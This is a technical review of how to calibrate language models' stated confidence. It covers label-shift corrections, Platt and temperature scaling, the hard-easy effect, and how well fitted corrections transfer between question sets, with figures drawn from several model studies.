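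The likelihood ratio, P(c | right) / P(c | wrong), measures how much more often the model states c when it is right than when it is wrong. The invented model stated 95% for 34 of its 70 right answers and 6 of its 30 wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is (34/70) / (6/30) = 2.43. Multiplying by the overall odds of 70/30 gives odds of 5.67, or a probability of 85%. If a model always states the same number, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the corrected probability equals the model's overall accuracy.

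Label shift is the assumption that the proportion of right answers differs between question types, but right answers as a group look the same in both, and so do wrong ones. The likelihood ratios are then the same for both types, and only the accuracy differs. Moreo gives the example of a classifier that reads lung X-rays during a pandemic. More patients have the disease, but a diseased lung looks the same as before. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier for the source data needs a correction when label shift occurs.

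The correction follows from subtracting the equation for the source questions from the equation for the target questions:

target log-odds = source log-odds + logit(A_target) − logit(A_source).

The Platt slope stays the same, and the intercept changes by the difference in the logit of accuracy between the two question types. Sun and colleagues derive the same rule in terms of probabilities, and Tasche reports that it is popular in credit risk for adjusting estimated default probabilities. Fitting Platt scaling separately on two question types would show whether their slopes and intercepts follow this rule.

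Suppose accuracy falls from 88% to 42%. In log-odds, that is a fall from 1.992 to −0.323, so the intercept falls by 2.315. An answer that the source map corrects to 95% has log-odds of 2.944. Subtracting 2.315 leaves 0.629, which is 65%. A corrected 80% becomes 28%, and a corrected 50% becomes 9%. Changing the temperature could not move the 80% below 50%.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation that satisfied the label shift assumption. The share of positive cases fell from 50% in the source data to 10% in the target data. The source calibration map had a mean squared calibration error of 0.016 on the target data, and adjusting it by Bayes' rule reduced this to 0.0002.

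Small errors in the source map can become larger after the adjustment. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error keeps its size in log-odds under label shift but can grow or shrink as a probability. A source map whose log-odds are 0.5 too high gives 95% where the true figure is 92%. After the shift from 88% to 42% accuracy, it gives 65% where the true figure is 53%, so the error grows from 3 percentage points to 12.

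Label shift is a strong assumption for question types. It requires the model to be as confident in its wrong answers to hard questions as in its wrong answers to easy ones, and likewise for its right answers. The model might well be more confident in its mistakes on questions about common misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, than in its mistakes on ordinary trivia. Moreo notes that label shift is typical of problems in which the label causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms, but here the label is whether the model's answer is right, which does not cause the question.

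### When the slope changes too

If the likelihood ratios differ between question types, the slope can change as well as the intercept. Suppose the stated log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean m₁ for right answers and m₀ for wrong ones, and the same variance v for both. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a straight line, and the ideal Platt parameters are

slope = (m₁ − m₀) / v

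intercept = logit(A) − (m₁² − m₀²) / (2v).

Suppose the source questions have A = 88%, m₁ = 2.5, m₀ = 1.5 and v = 1. The median stated probability is then 92% for right answers and 82% for wrong ones. The slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.01, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated. If accuracy falls to 42% and nothing else changes, the slope stays at 1, but a stated 95% should be corrected to 65%.

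If the model is also more confident in its wrong answers to the target questions (m₀ = 2.0), the slope falls to 0.5 and the intercept is −1.45. A stated 95% should then become 51%, and a stated 60% should become 22%, whereas moving only the intercept would turn the 60% into 13%. Adjusting only for accuracy leaves high probabilities too high and low ones too low.

The AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.64 in this example. Tasche shows that label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a different AUROC on the target questions rules out label shift. But the AUROC can also stay the same without label shift. If the gap between m₁ and m₀ and the standard deviation both doubled, the AUROC would stay at 0.76 but the slope would halve. The intercept can also change while accuracy stays the same. For example, if the model raised the log-odds of every stated probability by 1, the ideal intercept would fall by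 the value of the slope.

Kyriakou and colleagues found signs that accuracy and discrimination affect transfer separately. They trained a small classifier on a language model's internal states to predict whether the model's answers in French were right, then applied it to other languages. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, fell roughly in line with a language's distance from French, but calibration showed no such trend. The researchers suggest that calibration was more sensitive to differences in the model's accuracy between languages.

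### Why questions without answers cannot settle the matter

Checking the transfer condition directly requires measuring how often the model is right on the new questions at each stated probability. Without known answers, only the questions, the model's replies and the stated probabilities are available, and these can fit more than one explanation.

Suppose the invented model states 95% for 31% of the new questions, 80% for 43% and 60% for 26%. If the transfer condition holds, its accuracy is 0.31 × 85% + 0.43 × 65% + 0.26 × 50% = 67%, and the lookup table is correct. But label shift would produce the same shares if accuracy had fallen to 40%, and answers at 95% would then be right 62% of the time instead of 85%. We can't tell from the stated probabilities which explanation is right.

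Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with complete knowledge of the labeled source data and the target inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relationship between inputs and labels. In their example, the same data imply one error rate under covariate shift and a different one under label shift.

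A better calibration method cannot get around this, because correcting stated probabilities perfectly without labels is as hard as finding the accuracy without labels. If a method could make such corrections, averaging the corrected values would give the accuracy. Moreo proves this and also the converse, that a method that could find the proportion of right answers in any unlabelled set would give a perfect calibration map if applied to the answers at each stated value in turn.

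Knowing the overall accuracy on the new questions would not be enough either. Tasche compared eight ways of adjusting a classifier so that its average probability on new data would be 5%. Seven reached 5% or came very close, but their implied AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, so they assigned different probabilities to the same cases.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the shares of the stated values on the new questions must be a weighted average of their shares among right answers and among wrong answers. The invented model stated 95% for 49% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so label shift alone could not explain it stating 95% for 60% of the new questions. Passing this test does not confirm label shift, since the 31%, 43% and 26% above fit both explanations. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) shows how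 to estimate the calibration error on the target from unlabelled data if label shift is assumed.

The text of the questions contains far more information than the stated probabilities, and it helps when the source questions include every kind of question that appears in the target. One can then give more weight to the source questions that resemble the target ones. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that such weighting gives approximately valid calibration under covariate shift, provided the right weights are known or can be estimated. In the example of capitals and citations, counting each citation question four times as heavily as each capital question gives the correct 71%. But if the source questions had included no citations, no weighting could have revealed that the model gets only 65% of citation questions right.

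## How much does miscalibration differ between question types?

The same model can be well calibrated on one set of questions and extremely overconfident on another. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.5 percentage points on medical exam questions and 70.5 on short factual questions. A shared correction could still work despite such a difference, because the model might state high probabilities on one set and low ones on the other, while any given probability corresponds to the same accuracy in both. It therefore matters how closely a model's stated confidence follows its accuracy from one question type to the next.

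### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models the same six question sets, following an analysis plan they registered in advance. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave a probability for every option, and the option with the highest probability counted as its answer. On true-or-false questions, it gave one probability for its answer. In HaluEval, it rated a supplied answer that the prompt presented as the model's own. The researchers kept only the questions that all 11 models answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles from the law school admission test (LSAT).

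Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of 9 percentage points. Their results for the separate sets, weighted by number of questions, average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, the same gap. The table averages the 11 models on each set. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Mean stated | Right | Gap in points |
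|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Reading passages, four options | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | Science, four options | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles, five options | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |

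The overall overconfidence of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions. A test with more reading passages and fewer supplied answers could have shown underconfidence.

Models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. On the LSAT puzzles, GPT-4o stated an average probability of 86% and was right on 36%, while o3, a later OpenAI model, stated 82% and was right on 97%. In HaluEval, about half of the supplied answers are deliberately wrong, so accuracy is 52% for every model. The gap between stated probability and accuracy therefore shows how readily a model accepts a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 60% on average, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, stated 96%.

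A model can state similar confidence on different question sets but have quite different accuracy on them. o3's stated confidence averaged 83% on BoolQ, 83% on SciQ and 82% on the LSAT puzzles, but its accuracy was 86%, 98% and 97% respectively. A correction fitted on BoolQ would raise its probabilities by about three points on average, but the other two sets need an increase of about 15 points.

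### Changing only the difficulty

These sets differ in subject, format and difficulty all at once. In LifeEval, the task of guessing an age at death stays the same and only the difficulty changes. Suppose the question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25, with a margin of five years either way, and the model guesses 78 and states a probability of 35%. The researchers check that probability as follows:

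1. For each age from 73 to 83, they use US life tables to multiply the chance that the man survives to that age by the chance that he then dies at it.
2. They add up these products to get the true probability that the guess is within the margin.
3. They compare the result with the stated 35%.

LifeEval gives a true probability for every question, while most tests show only whether each answer was right. It also measures difficulty objectively, using life tables to calculate how likely the best possible guess is to fall within the margin. The models' guesses had an average true probability of about 53%, close to the 57% that the best possible guesses would have reached, so most of the error was in the stated probabilities.

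As the margin increased from one year to 20 years, the models' average stated probability rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. The stated probability rose by 46 points, which is 56% of the 82-point rise in the true probability.

Michael and colleagues use a hard-easy coefficient to measure how each model's overconfidence changes with difficulty. It is the slope of a line relating the two. For a model that guesses well, a coefficient of 0 means that stated confidence falls as fast as the true probability, and 1 means that it does not respond to difficulty at all. The coefficient averaged 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.996 and stated about 80% on average at every margin. Because the true probability behind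 that 80% varies with the margin, no calibration map that uses only the stated number can correct it. The two groups overlap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.192, lower than the 0.327 of Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model.

The chat models also gave rounder numbers, stating a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of replies, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. But rounding to the nearest 5% changes a probability by at most 2.5 points, so it cannot explain errors of 25 points. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a multiple of 5% in 90.1% of its replies but had an ECE of 4 points on LifeEval.

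Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public and probably appear in training data. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% from o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. In replies without any such evidence, the average coefficients were 0.197 and 0.728, close to the original figures. But DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had fewer than 50 such replies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence, with a coefficient of 0.177 on 692 replies.

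### Medical exams, obscure facts and competition mathematics

Wu and colleagues found much larger differences between question sets. They tested 12 models on MedQA (multiple-choice medical exam questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions without options) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers. Each model gave its answer and confidence together. Asking for several candidate answers reduced the overconfidence on SimpleQA. The table shows the ECE for five of the models, in percentage points.

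| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA ECE | MedQA right | MedQA ECE | AIME right | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 70.5 | 91.3% | 3.5 | 11.7% | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 49.0 | 91.8% | 3.3 | 65.0% | 24.2 |
| GPT-oss | 12.0% | 58.5 | 91.0% | 2.6 | 75.0% | 7.2 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.8 | 86.9% | 4.4 | 85.0% | 5.9 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1 | 80.8% | 14.2 | 15.0% | 84.7 |

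Across all 12 models, ECE ranged from 2.6 to 14.2 points on MedQA and from 49.0 to 84.2 points on SimpleQA. On AIME, ECE depended on whether the model could solve the problems. The AIME figures are less precise, with margins of error of about 6 to 12 points, because the set is small.

A model's mean stated probability can differ from its accuracy by at most the ECE. GPT-4o's mean must therefore have been between 88% and 95% on MedQA. On SimpleQA it was about 92%, assuming that the model was overconfident at every level. GPT-4o thus stated similar confidence on both sets, although it was right on 91% of MedQA questions and 21% of SimpleQA questions. DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence varied more. By the same reasoning, its mean was about 67% on SimpleQA and between 88% and 95% on MedQA, a difference of roughly 25 points, but its accuracy differed by 74 points.

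A correction fitted on the same kind of question removes most of this error. Wu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on another 1,000. This reduced the ECE of five models from 61–89 points to 1.5–6.0. For GPT-oss-120B, fitting on only 50 labelled questions gave an ECE of 6.3 points, close to the 6.0 from 1,000, but fitting on 25 gave 13.7.

However, these corrections seem to have learned little beyond each model's average accuracy on SimpleQA. Wu and colleagues' own measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, makes this visible. An answer with probability s scores s if it is right and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong, and declining to answer scores 0. If every answer from Llama 3.3, which is right on 19.4% of SimpleQA, had a probability of 19.4%, the mean score would be

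0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806) = 0.020.

The corrected probabilities scored only slightly higher, at 0.024. The same model answers 84% of MedQA questions correctly, so a correction that assigns most answers a probability near 19% would probably give values that are far too low there. Wu and colleagues note that the benefit depends on how well the questions used to fit the correction represent those the model is asked in use.

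### The hard-easy effect in people

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes 16 experiments and sub-experiments with two-option questions. Across them, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean stated confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) put the change from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 80% correct.

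Early studies often called a question hard if many participants got it wrong. This exaggerates the effect, because questions that participants missed by bad luck are counted as hard and also make the participants look overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities*, avoided the problem by fixing the difficulty in advance. They asked, for example, which of two cities had more people, and counted the question as easy if one population was much larger. From hard to easy questions, untrained participants' mean stated confidence rose only 37% as much as their accuracy. For eight people who had worked on such research and knew about the effect, the figure was 60%. The 56% for language models on LifeEval is similar, although the people gave probabilities from 50% to 100% and the models from 0% to 100%.

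The usual explanation is regression to the mean. As Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued, random error in judgement can produce both overconfidence and underconfidence. If people or models can only partly tell how hard a question is, their confidence moves less than their accuracy does. A simple version of this is

mean stated confidence = m + k(A − m),

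where A is the accuracy on a question type, m is the accuracy at which confidence is right on average and k is the share of any change in accuracy that shows up in confidence. Subtracting A gives

overconfidence = (1 − k)(m − A).

Suppose average confidence rises by k points for each one-point rise in accuracy, and the two are equal at m. If k is below 1, people are overconfident when their accuracy is below m and underconfident when it is above m. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants had k = 0.37 and m of about 78%, which implies 11 points of overconfidence at 60% accuracy and 11 points of underconfidence at 95%.

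The effect can appear even when a model is perfectly calibrated on its usual mix of questions, as in the earlier example of capitals and citations. If a model cannot tell easy questions from hard ones, the best it can do is state its average accuracy for both, which is too low for the easy ones and too high for the hard ones. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar weakness on a graduate economics exam. Models could identify the hardest tasks, but among the rest, their difficulty ratings had little relation to how often they succeeded.

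Some of the human effect may come from how researchers measured it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that random errors near the end of a scale can go only one way, so someone who should state 100% can err only downwards. Also, when chance lowers the measured accuracy on a test, the test looks harder and the people taking it look more overconfident. When they corrected a set of their own data for both problems, the slope relating overconfidence to accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20, no longer distinguishable from zero. LifeEval avoids the second problem because it calculates the true probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample of answers. The first problem may still contribute, since a probability that should be 9.6% has far more room to be too high than too low.

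### What this means for a correction

The hard-easy effect predicts that a correction fitted on hard questions can worsen calibration on easy ones, and vice versa. In Michael and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's average confidence on the LSAT puzzles was 86%, but its accuracy was 36%. Lowering the average to match the accuracy takes a shift of −2.35 in log-odds. On SciQ, where its average confidence was 92% and its accuracy 97%, the same shift would lower the average to 52% and increase the underconfidence from 5 points to 45. The SciQ correction would raise the LSAT average to 94% and increase the overconfidence from 50 points to 58. A shift fitted on easy questions can bring average confidence on hard ones closer to accuracy only if the model errs in the same direction on both.

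The harm also depends on the type of correction. On LifeEval's easiest questions, the models' average confidence is 80.5% and should be 92.0%. Either temperature scaling with T = 0.58 or an intercept that adds 1.02 to the log-odds closes this gap. On the hardest questions, where average confidence is 34.2% and should be 9.6%, the same temperature gives 24% and the same intercept gives 59%. The temperature helps here because it moves probabilities away from 50%, and the models' average was already below 50%. If their confidence had stayed at 80%, as Claude Haiku 3's did, both corrections would have raised it and made the overconfidence worse.

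Psychologists had the same worry about training people with feedback. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) warned in *Categorical Confidence* that someone who learns to be less confident on a hard task may become underconfident on an easy one, though they noted that earlier training had carried over modestly to some other tasks. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment, trained people were better calibrated overall than untrained people, but no more sensitive to difficulty. The researchers suggested that the trained people might have done better only because the test happened to be about as hard as their training questions.

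### Difficulty, subject and format

LifeEval shows that difficulty alone can turn overconfidence into underconfidence, since its questions share a subject and format. Subject seems to matter too. In Michael and colleagues' study, four models solved at least 95% of the LSAT puzzles, and each model's accuracy on the SAT reading questions was within about two points of its accuracy on the puzzles. All four were 5 to 13 points more confident on the puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, for example, stated 99.7% on the puzzles and was right on 95%, but stated 87% on the reading questions and was right on 94%. Its stated probabilities therefore need to be lowered for the puzzles and raised for the reading questions, even though its accuracy is about the same on both. The puzzles have five options and the reading questions have four, but an extra option seems unlikely to raise confidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues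 found no such difference in people. Psychology graduate students were right on 76% of both psychology and general knowledge questions, and were equally well calibrated on both.

The evidence on format is weaker. MedQA gives options and SimpleQA does not, but they also differ in subject and difficulty. A lack of options does not seem to be enough to cause severe overconfidence, since Grok-3 Mini and GPT-oss had ECEs of 6 and 7 points on AIME, which also lacks options. On BoolQ, models were overconfident at 82% accuracy, slightly above the point at which people become underconfident on two-option questions. This could be due to the subject, the two options or the request for a single probability, and the study does not separate them.

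Miscalibration can also depend on how researchers choose the questions. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of general knowledge questions that researchers had selected by hand or by unspecified methods with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Mean confidence was 73% for both, but overconfidence averaged 9 points on the selected sets and 1 point on the random ones. Even among hard sets with the same accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the random ones. Selected sets may contain too many trick questions, where knowledge that usually gives the right answer gives the wrong one. If a language model benchmark does too, a correction fitted on it would lower the model's confidence too much on ordinary questions.

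Difficulty also depends on the model, and these results come from older ones. Michael and colleagues tested models from 2024 to mid-2025, and Wu and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3.2, which dates from late 2025. Many of the same questions may be easy for newer models. On the LSAT puzzles, GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on average, while o3 was underconfident by 15, so a correction fitted to one model can shift its successor's probabilities in the wrong direction, even on the same questions.

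## What happens when a correction fitted on one set of questions is used on another?

A fitted correction works about as well on new questions from the same set as on the questions used to fit it. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling on one half of the MMLU exam questions, using token scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.091 on that half and from 0.183 to 0.090 on the other. So if a correction was fitted on enough questions but fails on a different set, the cause is probably a difference between the sets.

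### Two sets of questions, two different temperatures

Shen asked 11 small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and from TruthfulQA. Shen used 200 questions from each set to fit the corrections and the remaining 1,271 ARC and 617 TruthfulQA questions to test them. The correct option came first in all 817 questions in this version of TruthfulQA, so Shen shuffled the options before running the models.

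The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. The same stated confidence therefore needed very different corrections. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC, which turns a stated 90% into 91%, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which turns it into 56%. For Gemma 3 4B, the best temperature was 3.24 on ARC, which turns 90% into 66%, and 57.8 on TruthfulQA, which turns it into 51%.

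Shen did not test a correction fitted on one set on the other, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Assuming that Gemma 3 4B was overconfident at every confidence level, it stated about 95% on average on both sets. It was right on 73% of ARC and 41% of TruthfulQA. A Platt correction fitted on ARC would lower the average stated probability to about 73%, which would cut the overconfidence on TruthfulQA from 54 points to about 31. A Platt correction fitted on TruthfulQA would lower the average to about 41%, which would turn 22 points of overconfidence on ARC into about 31 points of underconfidence.

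Shen also tested how widely a single temperature can be shared. This comparison leaves out the eight combinations of model and question set in which the search ended at the highest temperature allowed. On the other 14, the ECE averages 0.224 without correction.

| Temperatures fitted | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| One for all models and both sets | 0.157 |
| One for each question set | 0.155 |
| One for each combination of model and set | 0.072 |

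Shen concludes from the fitted temperatures that task type, "not model identity alone", determines how much correction is needed. The averages don't support that emphasis well, since using a separate temperature for each question set, but not for each model, reduced the error by only 0.002. They also don't show that the model matters more, because Shen didn't test one temperature per model across both sets. That test would show whether a model's correction carries over.

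A correction fitted on one question set would probably have done badly on the other for some models. Qwen2.5-7B's stated probabilities were roughly 90% on both sets, but it answered 88% of one set correctly and 69% of the other. Any single value that replaced the 90% would be at least nine points from the model's accuracy on one of the sets. For Gemma 3 4B, the same calculation gives 16 points.

Some of Shen's statements about the methods are stronger than the detailed results support. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations, by 0.1 to 1.9 points, although Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression beat it throughout. All three methods made Qwen2.5-14B's calibration on ARC slightly worse, from an already low ECE of 0.023, although Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case. Shen also reports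 that all eight combinations at the highest temperature came within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum, but only five did.

Platt scaling made large gains on questions that a model usually got wrong, where the intercept matters most. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, the ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. But Shen tested each correction only on the question set it came from. The intercept reflects the model's accuracy on that set, which may differ from its accuracy on other questions.

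### A threshold with a guarantee, and what happens when it moves

Some users only need a rule for which answers to accept. Shen describes a procedure that gives such a rule a statistical guarantee. The user sets an error budget, for example that at most 20% of accepted answers may be wrong, and the procedure then works as follows:

1. Treat each distinct stated value among the 200 labelled answers as a possible threshold. For each one, count the n answers at or above it and the k errors among them.
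2. Find the highest error rate u that is still compatible with so few errors, by solving P(at most k errors in n answers, if the error rate is u) = 0.05 / m, where m is the number of possible thresholds.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which u is within the budget. If there is none, send every question to a human.

u is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. Dividing by m accounts for the possibility that, among many thresholds, one may look safe by luck. With probability at least 95%, the chosen threshold then keeps the true error rate within the budget, if later questions come from the same distribution as the 200.

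To meet the guarantee, a threshold's observed error rate must be well below the budget. If a threshold accepts all 200 answers and there are 20 possible thresholds, which is close to the average in Shen's data, a 20% budget allows at most 24 errors (12%) and a 10% budget allows at most 8 (4%). Even the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-14B, was wrong on 8% of ARC questions, and no model obtained a threshold at the 10% budget on either question set. At the 20% budget, three combinations of model and question set did. On ARC, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the questions, with an error rate of 8.1% on the test questions, and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3%, with an error rate of 10.8%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 43.6%, with an error rate of 14.2%.

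Shen then took thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% budget and used them on TruthfulQA. All five models tested went over the budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Three of the five (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B) had no certified threshold on ARC, so their failures are not evidence against the certificate. The experiment also transferred a threshold on the stated numbers rather than a fitted map.

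For four of the models, error went over budget because the threshold accepted almost every answer. Qwen2.5-7B stated such high probabilities on TruthfulQA that the ARC threshold accepted 99.8% of its answers. It was wrong on 30.8% of the whole set, which accounts for the 10.8 points over budget that Shen measured. Fitting a separate temperature on each set before comparing thresholds changed little for Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models. It brought Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points over budget to 0.9, but only because the threshold accepted 35% of its answers instead of 99%. For Gemma 3 4B, the threshold accepted no answers after the fitting.

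### Hundreds of transfers between tasks

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) took corrections fitted to stated probabilities on one task and applied them to another, in 1,176 transfers. Each model in their study acts as a judge: it sees a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and states a number from 0 to 1 for how correct that answer is. Seeing the reference should make this easier than judging one's own answer without one. The eight tasks include school mathematics, exam questions, reading comprehension, summarising and programming.

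The main experiment used eight open judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers fitted each map on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from another, for a total of 448 transfers. For comparison, they also fitted maps on 16 answers from the target task. The table gives averages over all transfers, and the last column shows how often a correction made the Brier score worse.

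| Correction | Brier score | ECE | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.393 | |
| Temperature, fitted on another task | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Isotonic, fitted on another task | 0.336 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Platt, fitted on another task | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature, 16 target answers | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt, 16 target answers | 0.278 | 0.257 | 12% |

Platt scaling was the better method for Shen's weakest models within one question set, but it did worse than temperature scaling when fitted on one set and used on another. The likely reason is that its intercept carries over the accuracy on the source task, which 24 answers determine only roughly. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope was close to zero, so the correction gave every answer nearly the same probability, the source accuracy. Temperature scaling can only move a probability towards 50% or away from it,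 which limits the damage it can do on an unfamiliar task.

The transferred temperature improved the judges' Brier score from 0.414 to 0.267, but that is still slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% for every answer. It seems to have helped mainly by making extreme probabilities less extreme, and almost any change that did so would have helped these judges.

The ECE figures also need some caution because the researchers sorted 24 test answers into four bins of six. With so few answers per bin, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an ECE of about 0.16 if half the answers were right. The Brier score doesn't have this binning problem.

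Judges that started with better Brier scores benefited less from a correction fitted on another task. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299, and a Platt map from another task raised their score by 0.018 on average, making it worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, the increase was 0.052. Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive because it rests on few judges, only one of them a frontier model. The trend makes sense, however, because a correction meant for another task can do more harm to probabilities that are already nearly right.

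There was only weak evidence that transfers fail mostly between tasks with very different accuracy. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Noise probably hides part of any real relationship, because the researchers estimated each accuracy from only 16 answers. A gap in accuracy also does no harm if the stated probabilities fall along with the accuracy, as with the medical questions in the earlier example.

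### When every transfer helps

The most favourable results come from confidence expressed in words. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three language models read each answer and estimate how confident its wording sounded. They fitted Platt scaling to the average estimate separately on MMLU, the reading questions of SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, then applied each fitted correction to all three sets. A language model rewrote the answers with phrases such as "probably" to match the corrected probability, and the same three models judged the new wording.

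The ECE, averaged over five models, fell in all six transfers between different question sets, by 12% to 47%. The correction fitted on TruthfulQA reduced the ECE on SQuAD by 47%, slightly more than the 43% reduction from SQuAD's own correction.

Yeh and colleagues explain this by the direction of the errors. The answers sounded too confident on all three sets, by 5 points on MMLU, 29 on SQuAD and 36 on TruthfulQA, so every correction lowered confidence, which every set needed. Transferred corrections came closest to a set's own correction when the two sets were overconfident by similar amounts. No set was underconfident on average, so the experiment could not produce the harm that the hard-easy effect predicts for easy questions.

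A correction can also lower the ECE and still overcorrect. On SQuAD, the wording did not separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), so a map fitted there should assign about 56%, the models' accuracy on that set, to nearly every answer. The models were right 72% of the time on MMLU, so the SQuAD correction probably replaced a slight average overconfidence there with about 16 points of underconfidence. The ECE still fell by about a fifth because the original wording was a poor guide to individual answers, which had raised the ECE even though the average was nearly right.

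### From easy mathematics to hard mathematics and back

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* also moves fitted maps between question sets, but it uses internal token probabilities, not stated numbers. Confidence here is the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. The researchers fitted maps for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on the school mathematics of GSM8K and on the harder GSMHard. They then applied each map to the other question set or to the other model. The table shows the ECE on the target. (The paper calls its second method Platt scaling, but for this kind of confidence it is temperature scaling of the token scores.)

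| Fitted on | Used on | No correction | Isotonic | Temperature | Target's own isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
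| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 | 0.056 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 | 0.064 |

The first four rows show the asymmetry described earlier. Llama's average confidence on GSM8K was 99%, and it answered 82% of the questions correctly. On GSMHard its average confidence was 97%, but it answered only 35% correctly. A correction fitted on GSM8K therefore lowers confidence too little on GSMHard, and one fitted on GSMHard lowers it too much on GSM8K. The exception is Qwen's temperature from GSMHard, which slightly improved calibration on GSM8K, apparently because Qwen's token probabilities were so close to 100% that even a temperature of 4.48 hardly changed them.

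A lack of data cannot explain these failures, since the researchers fitted the GSM8K maps on 7,473 questions and the GSMHard maps on 919. Isotonic maps brought the ECE below 0.08 in every case when they were fitted and used on the same question set.

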